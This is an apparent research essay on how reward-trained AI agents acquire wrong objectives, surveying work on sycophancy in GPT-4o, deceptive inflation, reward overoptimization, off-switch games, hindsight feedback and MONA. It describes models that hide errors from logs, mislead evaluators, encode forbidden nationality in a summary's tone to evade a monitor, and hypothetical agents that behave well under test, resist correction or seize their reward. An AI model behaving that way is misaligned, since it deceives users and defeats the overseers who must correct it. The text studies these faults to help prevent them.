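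OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem with its ChatGPT update and about five to withdraw the update completely. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also links the withdrawal to complaints.

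In most respects this episode supports the optimist. The fault was easy to see, users complained, and OpenAI could restore the old version. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a five-day mistake could affect many people. Restoring the old model didn't undo any impulsive decisions they had made.

The checks before launch were also less independent than they looked. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to training. Those ratings could show whether training had worked, but not whether the reward was a good one. The testers' unease had a different source and was closer to the truth. A subtler fault, such as advice that sided with users slightly more often each month, would probably have caused fewer complaints and lasted longer.

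### Harm that comes after the rating

People can't see some harms when they give ratings because the harms haven't happened yet. For example, a fitness assistant might update its weights every week and recommend a training plan that damages knees after six months. By the time the first user's knee gives way, the assistant has used 26 versions of its weights, and her latest ratings don't show which version caused the damage. If 1,000 people start using the product each week, 26,000 have by then started plans that may injure them.

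One response is to wait before judging. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes suggests that people who reward an AI system by pressing a button could wait to press it until they were sure they wouldn't regret it. He also suggests an undo option that would reverse whatever the system learned from a mistaken press. OpenAI took a similar lesson from GPT-4o, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

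Waiting to collect ratings makes them more accurate, but it also delays the discovery of a wrong objective. If the system accepts ratings only after 60 days, a wrong objective runs for at least 60 days, a loss of 909 units in the model above. The agent also gets fewer rewards, so the method suits only agents that can learn from rare ones. Byrnes expects developers to build such agents anyway on the way to human-level AI. An undo option can restore the assistant's old weights, but it can't reverse harm already done, such as a knee injury.

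### Seeing only part of what happened

Waiting won't reveal a wrong objective if the person giving feedback never sees the harm it does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the example of an assistant that installs software by typing commands. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it by adding a few characters to a command. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If she assumes it never attempted one, training favours hiding errors.

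In general, let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, let $O(s)$ be what the person sees of it, and let $B(s' \mid O(s))$ be the probability she then gives to each course of events $s'$ that might have produced what she saw. Her comparisons reflect

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s'),$$

which is how good the events look to her. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary training on such comparisons, even with unlimited data, leads to a policy that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

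The fitness assistant could face the same incentive. Its weekly report can mention that the user's resting heart rate has been abnormally high, or omit this. The week is worth 4 to the user if the report includes the warning, because she can see a doctor, and 1 if the report omits it. When she reads a report without a warning, she believes with probability $p$ that the assistant has hidden something, and otherwise assumes a healthy week worth 8. She therefore values the week at $8 - 7p$, which is more than 4 whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. If $p$ is 10%, she values the week at 7.3 when its true value is 1.

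Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that looks better than a reference policy while causing the person to overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent corrects a person's unduly low opinion of its work but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was sound and leaves no time to plan the next step. They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the person sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

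Making users more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. In another example, a program produces no message when it installs successfully, and a user who distrusts silence teaches the assistant to fill the log with details she doesn't want to read.

More feedback may not help. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't reveal how much the user minds the suppression. When Lang and colleagues gave a learning algorithm a correct description of what a simulated user saw and believed, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The ordinary method found it in none. Their analysis leaves out agents that report their own results, such as an investment manager that assures a client his money is growing when it isn't.

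Researchers have found similar effects with human evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model on answering questions about texts and writing programs, where software could check whether it was right. Expert evaluators judged answers from before and after the training. Approval rose by more than correctness did, and the evaluators made more mistakes, in particular by accepting more wrong answers. The researchers measured the increase in accepted wrong answers on items that both versions of the model had got wrong, so a change in which questions the model could answer doesn't explain it.

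That study and the analysis by Lang and colleagues are two years old, but later work has similar findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. It reports that more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In one of its benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

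*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how faithful models were to sources it calls confirming and opposing. The figures below are for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Gap in faithfulness, direct answer | Gap in faithfulness, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 points | 12.4 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 26.1 points | 40.7 points |

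When answering directly, the larger model was faithful 95.7% of the time with confirming sources but only 69.6% with opposing ones. A user who hasn't read the source can't see the difference, so her rating can't correct it. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but here the larger model and the longer reasoning both widened the gap.

### Faults that appear only in new situations

An agent can behave well in every situation people have tried and still behave badly in a new one. The fitness assistant trained on office workers seemed sound until a nurse on night shifts used it. If a user works nights in about one week in fifty, a twelve-week trial has a 78% chance of including no night-shift weeks.

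Byrnes illustrates goal misgeneralisation with people who avoid addictive drugs. Their brains would reward them for taking the drug, but they reject the plan because they judge it by what they have already learned to value. Since they never take the drug, the reward never changes what they value. Most people would call this wise, but a programmer who had written the reward function would say the agent has stopped following it.

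Feedback often corrects a wrong objective. Byrnes notes that an agent that keeps learning is rewarded or penalised as soon as it tries something new, so the situation is no longer new. He makes exceptions for actions the agent can't reverse and situations it deliberately avoids. If an agent copies itself to another computer or rewrites its own reward function, for example, the penalty arrives too late.

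A learned reward function can also fail outside the situations it was trained on, even if the policy pursues it faithfully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true scores. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise.

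Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. The true scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method of optimisation, the proxy's size and the amount of data. For the best of $n$ answers, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000, the most that the team tried, gives only 0.66. Anyone watching only the proxy score would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop at 150.

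Larger proxies and more data improved the true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A user who makes one comparison a week, between two weeks of exercise, would need 38 years to supply that many, though a reward function with three weights should need far fewer than a language model does.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the effect of training a new proxy on fresh feedback at regular intervals. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by $\beta d \ln k$. With $d = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the final true score is 3.1 with one round and 7.3 with four. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that developers should keep correcting the reward while the agent learns. But the team left the calculation for others to test,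 and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The experiment also assumed that the feedback was always right, whereas real evaluators may prefer answers that only look good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found much the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

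A fault in the objective may also go unnoticed until the agent becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty reward functions for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. When they made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, the true reward fell with five of the nine functions. In four of those cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at some level of capability.

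In one experiment, agents controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to shorten the average journey time, but the reward function measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed it slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. If ten cars travel at 50 km/h after a merge, their average speed is 50 km/h. If one car stays stopped and the other nine travel at 60 km/h, the average rises to 54 km/h, even though the stopped car makes no progress.

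Tests on the smaller agents would have given little warning of this. Checking whether the reward function correlated with the true aim might have caught it, because in this case the correlation was negative. But other faulty reward functions did harm despite a positive correlation, so the same check could have missed them. Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent of small or medium size. They scored three detectors by how often each rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, but on every task at least one detector scored above 70%, which gives some support to using several different checks.

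Both 2022 studies used systems much weaker than today's, so their curves and thresholds may not apply now. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

### An agent that expects correction

Today's developers can usually repair a faulty agent by switching it off, changing its reward function or training environment, and trying again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, and thinks it works well and will keep working for a while. For example, in the game Coast Runners, a boat collected points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its designers could respond by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course.

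He expects it to fail once agents become good enough at planning. A skilled planner plans for obstacles, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. If developers correct every agent they catch misbehaving, correction is an obstacle to any agent with a different objective. A capable agent would therefore behave well while developers could still correct it, and meanwhile gather resources or copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach. More testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal the wrong objective sooner, because the bad behaviour would begin only when correction no longer worked.

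Good test results could become less informative if more capable agents are better at recognising tests. Suppose that of 100 agents, 50 are sound, 40 misbehave during tests and 10 misbehave only afterwards. Sixty agents pass, and testing has reduced the share that are faulty from 50% to 17%. Now suppose that the agents are more capable, so that only 10 misbehave during tests and 40 misbehave only afterwards. Ninety agents pass, and 44% of them are faulty. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think that the agents had improved.

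The argument assumes that the agent cares about results beyond the next correction and judges them by its current objective. Armstrong's work on motivated value selection shows that designers have some control over this, although his method of making an agent indifferent to correction has serious side effects. Errors can also be hidden without such a plan. The software assistant described by Lang and colleagues learns to suppress messages because users rate the result more highly.

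The main reply to Byrnes is that developers learn from each correction. On this view, agents will probably try to hide misbehaviour before they are good at it, and their failed attempts will warn developers. Byrnes accepts that such signs may appear, but predicts that developers will train away the visible behaviour, think they have solved the problem and carry on without fixing the cause.

A commenter on his post argued that the danger depends largely on when the patches stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in better methods. If they last until AI systems are well beyond that level, those systems may have time to help with safety research. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted to make itself safe. Another commenter replied that companies have not learned from their failures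 so far. GPT-4o is mixed evidence. After the failure, OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, but it had known about the risk beforehand.

Another argument for optimism is that a wrong objective makes an agent less useful. Nobody can do much with an AI researcher whose papers look convincing but don't work, so companies may have to solve the problem to make money. Byrnes replies that companies can avoid most such failures by withholding the reward until they have checked the result. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the owner can wait for the money to arrive and investigate how the agent earned it. The agent would then be profitable without caring about anyone's welfare, and withholding the reward would work until the agent could seize control of it.

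He concedes that the same method doesn't work for AI safety research, because people can't reliably tell whether the result is right. Experts have disagreed about such questions for years, and wrong arguments have convinced some of them. An agent rewarded for convincing them could therefore give bad advice about how to detect wrong objectives, including its own, for a long time before anyone noticed.

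## Which changes to the design would help?

Testing and waiting catch some wrong objectives, but designers can also change what the agent learns from. They can keep the agent unsure of its objective, collect ratings after people have seen the consequences, reward it one step at a time, or give it better objectives to choose from. Each change has a drawback, and ratings based on consequences are hard to combine with step-by-step rewards.

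### Keeping the agent uncertain

The fitness assistant could keep a probability for each possible setting of its weights, as Dewey's value learner would, instead of pursuing one setting at a time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game, which later papers call an assistance game. The human knows the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Both players receive the human's reward, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to help her get coffee rather than try to get it for itself.

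Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot doesn't know $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52 and she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might conclude that she mainly wants paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she has little preference between them and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 of her own output and gains 3.2 from the robot's. A fitness user does something similar when she gives one star to a plan she only mildly dislikes, to make sure the assistant learns that she dislikes it.

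Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If she can tell which case holds, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

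A real judge makes mistakes. If she wrongly approves a bad action with probability $q$, deferring is worth $6 - 8q$, which falls below the value of stopping when $q$ exceeds 0.75. This margin for error shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. In the table, the payoffs are the same and she is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
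|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 95% confidence, the robot does better to ignore a judge who is wrong one time in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows the action, and $C$ the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of deferring is

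$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person is more likely to allow better actions. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the second term should outweigh the first and the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

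### Does deference last?

One objection is that an agent that keeps learning about its user will eventually reach the bottom of that table and stop deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a discussion of this as the "problem of fully updated deference". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related weakness in their model, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

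An agent that has learned what its user wants can serve her by overruling her mistakes, if her true objective is among the candidates it considers. But uncertainty among the candidates gives no protection against a fault that all of them share. Suppose an assistant's candidates are all weightings of steps, sleep and heart rate, and the user's knee is getting worse. The assistant can still become 99% sure of one weighting, and it will then treat her attempts to stop the running plan as errors because none of the candidates accounts for her knee.

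A footnote to the off-switch paper gives another reply. Even a robot that knows exactly what a person values may lack a fact she knows, so it still has a reason to listen to her. The user may know that she is coming down with flu before her watch shows any sign of it. This reason weakens as the agent's information improves, and it disappears if the agent learns everything relevant that she knows.

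Designers could also try to stop the agent from becoming too sure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions human actions after which a robot "would typically lose situational confidence and choose not to act". A similar mechanism could make the agent stop and ask when the user does something that none of its candidate objectives explains. Alternatively, the agent could learn that people want to be able to correct it, since almost anyone would say so if asked. It would then leave the switch alone even when it expected to disagree with the person's decision. But it would have to learn this preference correctly and give it enough weight against the steps and sleep it was also trying to improve.

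Adding uncertainty to make an agent safer also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for permission but less valuable, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Assistance games are also hard to solve computationally. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used small grids with about ten or fewer possible reward settings, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. If all of those settings were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 yes-or-no answers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly.

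Having several users adds another difficulty, because they may misreport what they want. In the football example, the coach and the user together gave each plan 13 points. The coach could break the tie against the moderate plan by claiming to rate it 4 instead of 5. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a game where people show their preferences by making choices that affect their own rewards, so misleading the robot lowers those rewards. The researchers explore how far this discourages people from misleading it.

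Making an agent uncertain about its objective doesn't stop it from asking leading questions, even if its only user is honest. To prevent this, the objective has to depend on facts the agent can't change, as in uninfluenceable learning.

### Showing people the consequences first

Asking users to rate advice after they have seen the results would help, because an assistant can raise an immediate rating by making its user too hopeful. Suppose it tells her that a running plan is easy on the knees, and this raises her forecast for the plan from 6 to 9. In fact the plan has a 30% chance of injuring her. It is worth 1 if it does and 8 if it doesn't, so its average value is 5.9. The reassurance adds three points if she rates the plan straight away, but nothing by itself if she rates it after seeing what happened.

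Waiting for real consequences can take months and exposes people to harm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes simulating them. After a conversation, a language model predicts what the user would do and what would result, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that prediction. This model doesn't read the assistant's claims when it predicts the outcome of a given decision. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't make a decision's predicted outcome look better by what it says. With ordinary feedback, the evaluator has to predict the outcome herself, and the assistant's words affect her prediction.

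The researchers tested the method with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, chose between three products or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.67.

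For each task, Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes, supplying 11,000 comparisons. The table shows results for a Llama 2 7B chatbot trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
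| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The small simulator worked nearly as well as the large one, which supports the claim that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of a Llama 3 8B chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot once before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and once after.

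| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a system that selects its objective by ratings. The two chatbots look the same in that row, although one served most of its customers worse. A company that asked for a rating at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

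Training on simulated shopping also had some effect on other tests. Average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B model to 0.50, whereas training on immediate feedback lowered it slightly to 0.43. On a test of flattery, where lower is better, the score improved only from 0.685 to 0.667.

### What a simulation leaves out

These people tested the finished chatbots but didn't supply the feedback that trained them. The researchers also gave them requirements that were clearly either met or not, such as a television having 8K resolution. Whether a fitness plan went well is much less definite.

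Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight gives nearly correct comparisons if it covers a long enough period, but that period may have to be very long. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and each later day counts 1% less than the day before. After a month of hindsight, the estimated difference between two policies can still be wrong by up to 73 points out of a possible 100. After a year, it can be wrong by up to about 2.5. Simulation can cover the year in minutes, so it could reveal sooner that a plan damages knees, but only if the simulator predicts the damage. If nobody has found out yet that a new kind of training injures people, the simulator will show a healthy, pleased user even when the training would injure a real one.

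Relying on simulated outcomes gives up the unforeseen discoveries that Silver and Sutton wanted from experience. A company could use both methods, simulating outcomes before launch and collecting real ratings afterwards. Liang and colleagues also expect that situations with several stages of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to what the user does.

Ratings given in hindsight still measure approval rather than welfare. A simulated user who never discovers her mistake would presumably give a good rating, as some of Claude's real users did, unless the simulation also revealed the truth to the evaluator.

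### Rewarding one step at a time

In 2014, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who worked on the backflip experiment, proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action a person would approve of most. They don't plan a series of actions to maximize approval, so they have no reason to take an action whose only benefit is making later approval easier to get.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA counts only the reward for the current step, and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the future:

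$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

Suppose that on Monday the fitness assistant can either suggest a walk or offer to write the user's weekly report. A trainer scores the walk 5 and the offer 4, seeing no harm in the offer but not much use. On Friday, the week scores 6 if the user went for the walk and 9 if the assistant wrote the report. Ordinary training adds the two days' scores, giving 11 for the walk and 13 for the report, so the assistant learns to take over the report. MONA uses only Monday's scores, so the assistant learns to suggest the walk, even if the trainer suspects nothing wrong with the offer.

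Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Setting | What ordinary training taught the agent | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | To write correct but very easy tests | Lower measured reward, but better programs on independent tests |
| A language model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | About the best score possible without using nationality |
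| A simulated agent should push one block into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera with one block and then push in both | One block, as intended |

In the loan setting, the researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty by describing the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little disposable income. When the researchers switched the nationalities, this model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's didn't change.

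These experiments are small. Both language-model settings have only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to act like a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. In one loan experiment they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information, so the monitor probably didn't cause the hiding. But the experiments show that a model can learn to get round its evaluation without anyone suggesting how.

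MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The agent also has an incentive to make its next action look more promising to the overseer than it is. Designers can help by making each step short enough to judge, such as one message instead of a week's plan, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

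### Why MONA conflicts with hindsight

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action before its consequences are known. To test what happens otherwise, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan application and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned again to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, because the fixed copy detected it. They argue that Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback has the same weakness, and that advanced systems will be safer with foresight feedback and separate remedies for flattery.

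Each team therefore recommends something that the other warns against. Someone who judges a plan in advance can fall for false promises, as the shoppers did, while someone who judges it by its results can reward methods she didn't understand. The better choice depends on which mistake is more likely. For a chatbot that recommends televisions, false promises are the main danger and the outcome is easy to check. For an agent that works for weeks with access to its own records, hidden methods are a bigger worry.

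Farquhar and colleagues describe several options between basing approval only on predictions and basing it only on results. For example, the overseer could ask a prediction market how useful an action will be, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and raise their forecasts without telling anyone why. Researchers don't yet know how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from this question.

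Even if MONA trains the policy in a two-level system, the upper level still chooses the reward function by how well its results please people. It could therefore keep a reward function that leads to a hidden trick, even though the policy never planned one. Designers would also have to limit what the upper level can learn from results, but this learning is the part of the proposal that Silver and Sutton most want to keep.

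### Would this give up long-range planning?

Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective plans that people wouldn't have thought of. Byrnes points out that Farquhar and colleagues describe such plans in very similar terms but treat them as a danger. He thinks both descriptions are accurate, because a creative long-term plan that nobody understands makes an agent more capable and less safe.

The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that training with MONA would probably not have produced the move, since no overseer would have approved it. They reply that the move was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward function may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score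 could be a discovery or an exploit, and people can't always tell which.

They also argue that MONA allows more than imitation, because it is easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one. A trainer who had never considered naps for a nurse on night shifts might approve of them once the assistant explained its reasons. But a trainer who distrusted naps would reject them, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to. Letting the assistant argue its case also gives it more chances to mislead the trainer in a single step.

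Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting and that human-level AI will probably need long-term goals, though he wishes it didn't. If he is right, companies that use MONA will fall behind those that don't. Farquhar and colleagues suggested MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, but they didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to manage with monitoring and repairs. A designer could apply the same reasoning within one product, using ordinary training for playlists and MONA for anything that could injure the user or change the system's own records.

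### Designing better reward functions

None of these methods supplies a good objective if all the candidates are bad. In the post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for researchers to work on this problem directly. Its companion, *Reward Function Design*, discusses which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, and draws on human social instincts for clues.

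Byrnes believes that in most people the brain's built-in rewards make kindness and following norms attractive for their own sake. If someone they admire takes up skateboarding, for example, they become more likely to want to try it. A person without such drives would cooperate only when it benefited them. He argues that an agent rewarded for steps and sleep would be like that person.

Byrnes has been trying to find out how the brain produces social motives, and says he doesn't know yet. He suspects that the reward depends on what the brain's planning system is doing as well as on behaviour and its results. Suppose two fitness assistants recommend the same rest day, one so that the user's tendon will recover and the other so that she will be grateful and give five stars. Their actions and her watch's readings are identical, so a reward function based only on those can't distinguish the two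 assistants, but one that could also inspect their plans might.

This would extend the candidate set in a way that more sensors can't. But researchers would need a reliable way to read an agent's plans, and training might teach the agent to plan in a form that would be misread. The loan model learned something similar when it moved forbidden information from its words into its tone, although its monitor had access only to the model's text, not its internal workings.

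Human instincts are also an uncertain guide to safety. Byrnes himself describes how Europeans in the Americas killed or enslaved people they could have traded with, even though those Europeans presumably had ordinary social instincts. Instincts that usually restrain people among neighbours of similar strength might not restrain an agent far more powerful than everyone around it.

One reply to *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that no single number, however cleverly designed, would remain safe under heavy optimisation, and that training data, constraints and tools for inspecting models also matter. Another reply counted assistance games and rewards for curiosity as part of the proposed field. A comment on *Reward Function Design* pointed out that even a perfect reward function would leave the problem of goal misgeneralisation.

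### Measuring outcomes

A more modest way to improve the candidates is to add measures of how people fare. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots and the shopping study by Liang and colleagues both evaluated chatbots with such measures and found problems that ratings had missed.

Selecting an objective with such a measure would be slow. If individual scores for social satisfaction have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each group would need about 320 people for the 0.19-point drop in the three-week trial to be twice its standard error. A large company could easily recruit that many people, but if it ran one three-week trial at a time, it could make only 17 comparisons a year. A single user could never provide enough data to detect such a small effect on herself.

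Rewarding an assistant for its user's answers to a well-being questionnaire would also give it the same incentive to influence those answers as it has to influence star ratings. Keeping some outcome measures out of training and using them only for checks would preserve their value as a warning, but the objective would then omit them.

The table sets the four changes against the faults in the earlier sections.

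| Fault | Uncertain agent | Hindsight feedback | MONA | Better objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate omits something | No | No | Partly, if the overseer notices the omission | Yes, if someone finds a good one |
| The agent resists correction | Yes, while it expects to learn from the person | No | Yes, if resisting takes several steps that the overseer wouldn't approve | Possibly |
| The agent influences its ratings | No | Partly: false promises earn less | Partly: one-step flattery remains | Possibly |
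| Approval differs from welfare | No | Partly: people see some consequences | No | Partly, with outcome measures |
| People notice harm late | Partly, if the agent asks first and the person can foresee the harm | Partly, if the simulation predicts the harm | Partly, if the overseer can foresee the harm | No |
| The policy pursues something other than its objective | No | No | No | No |
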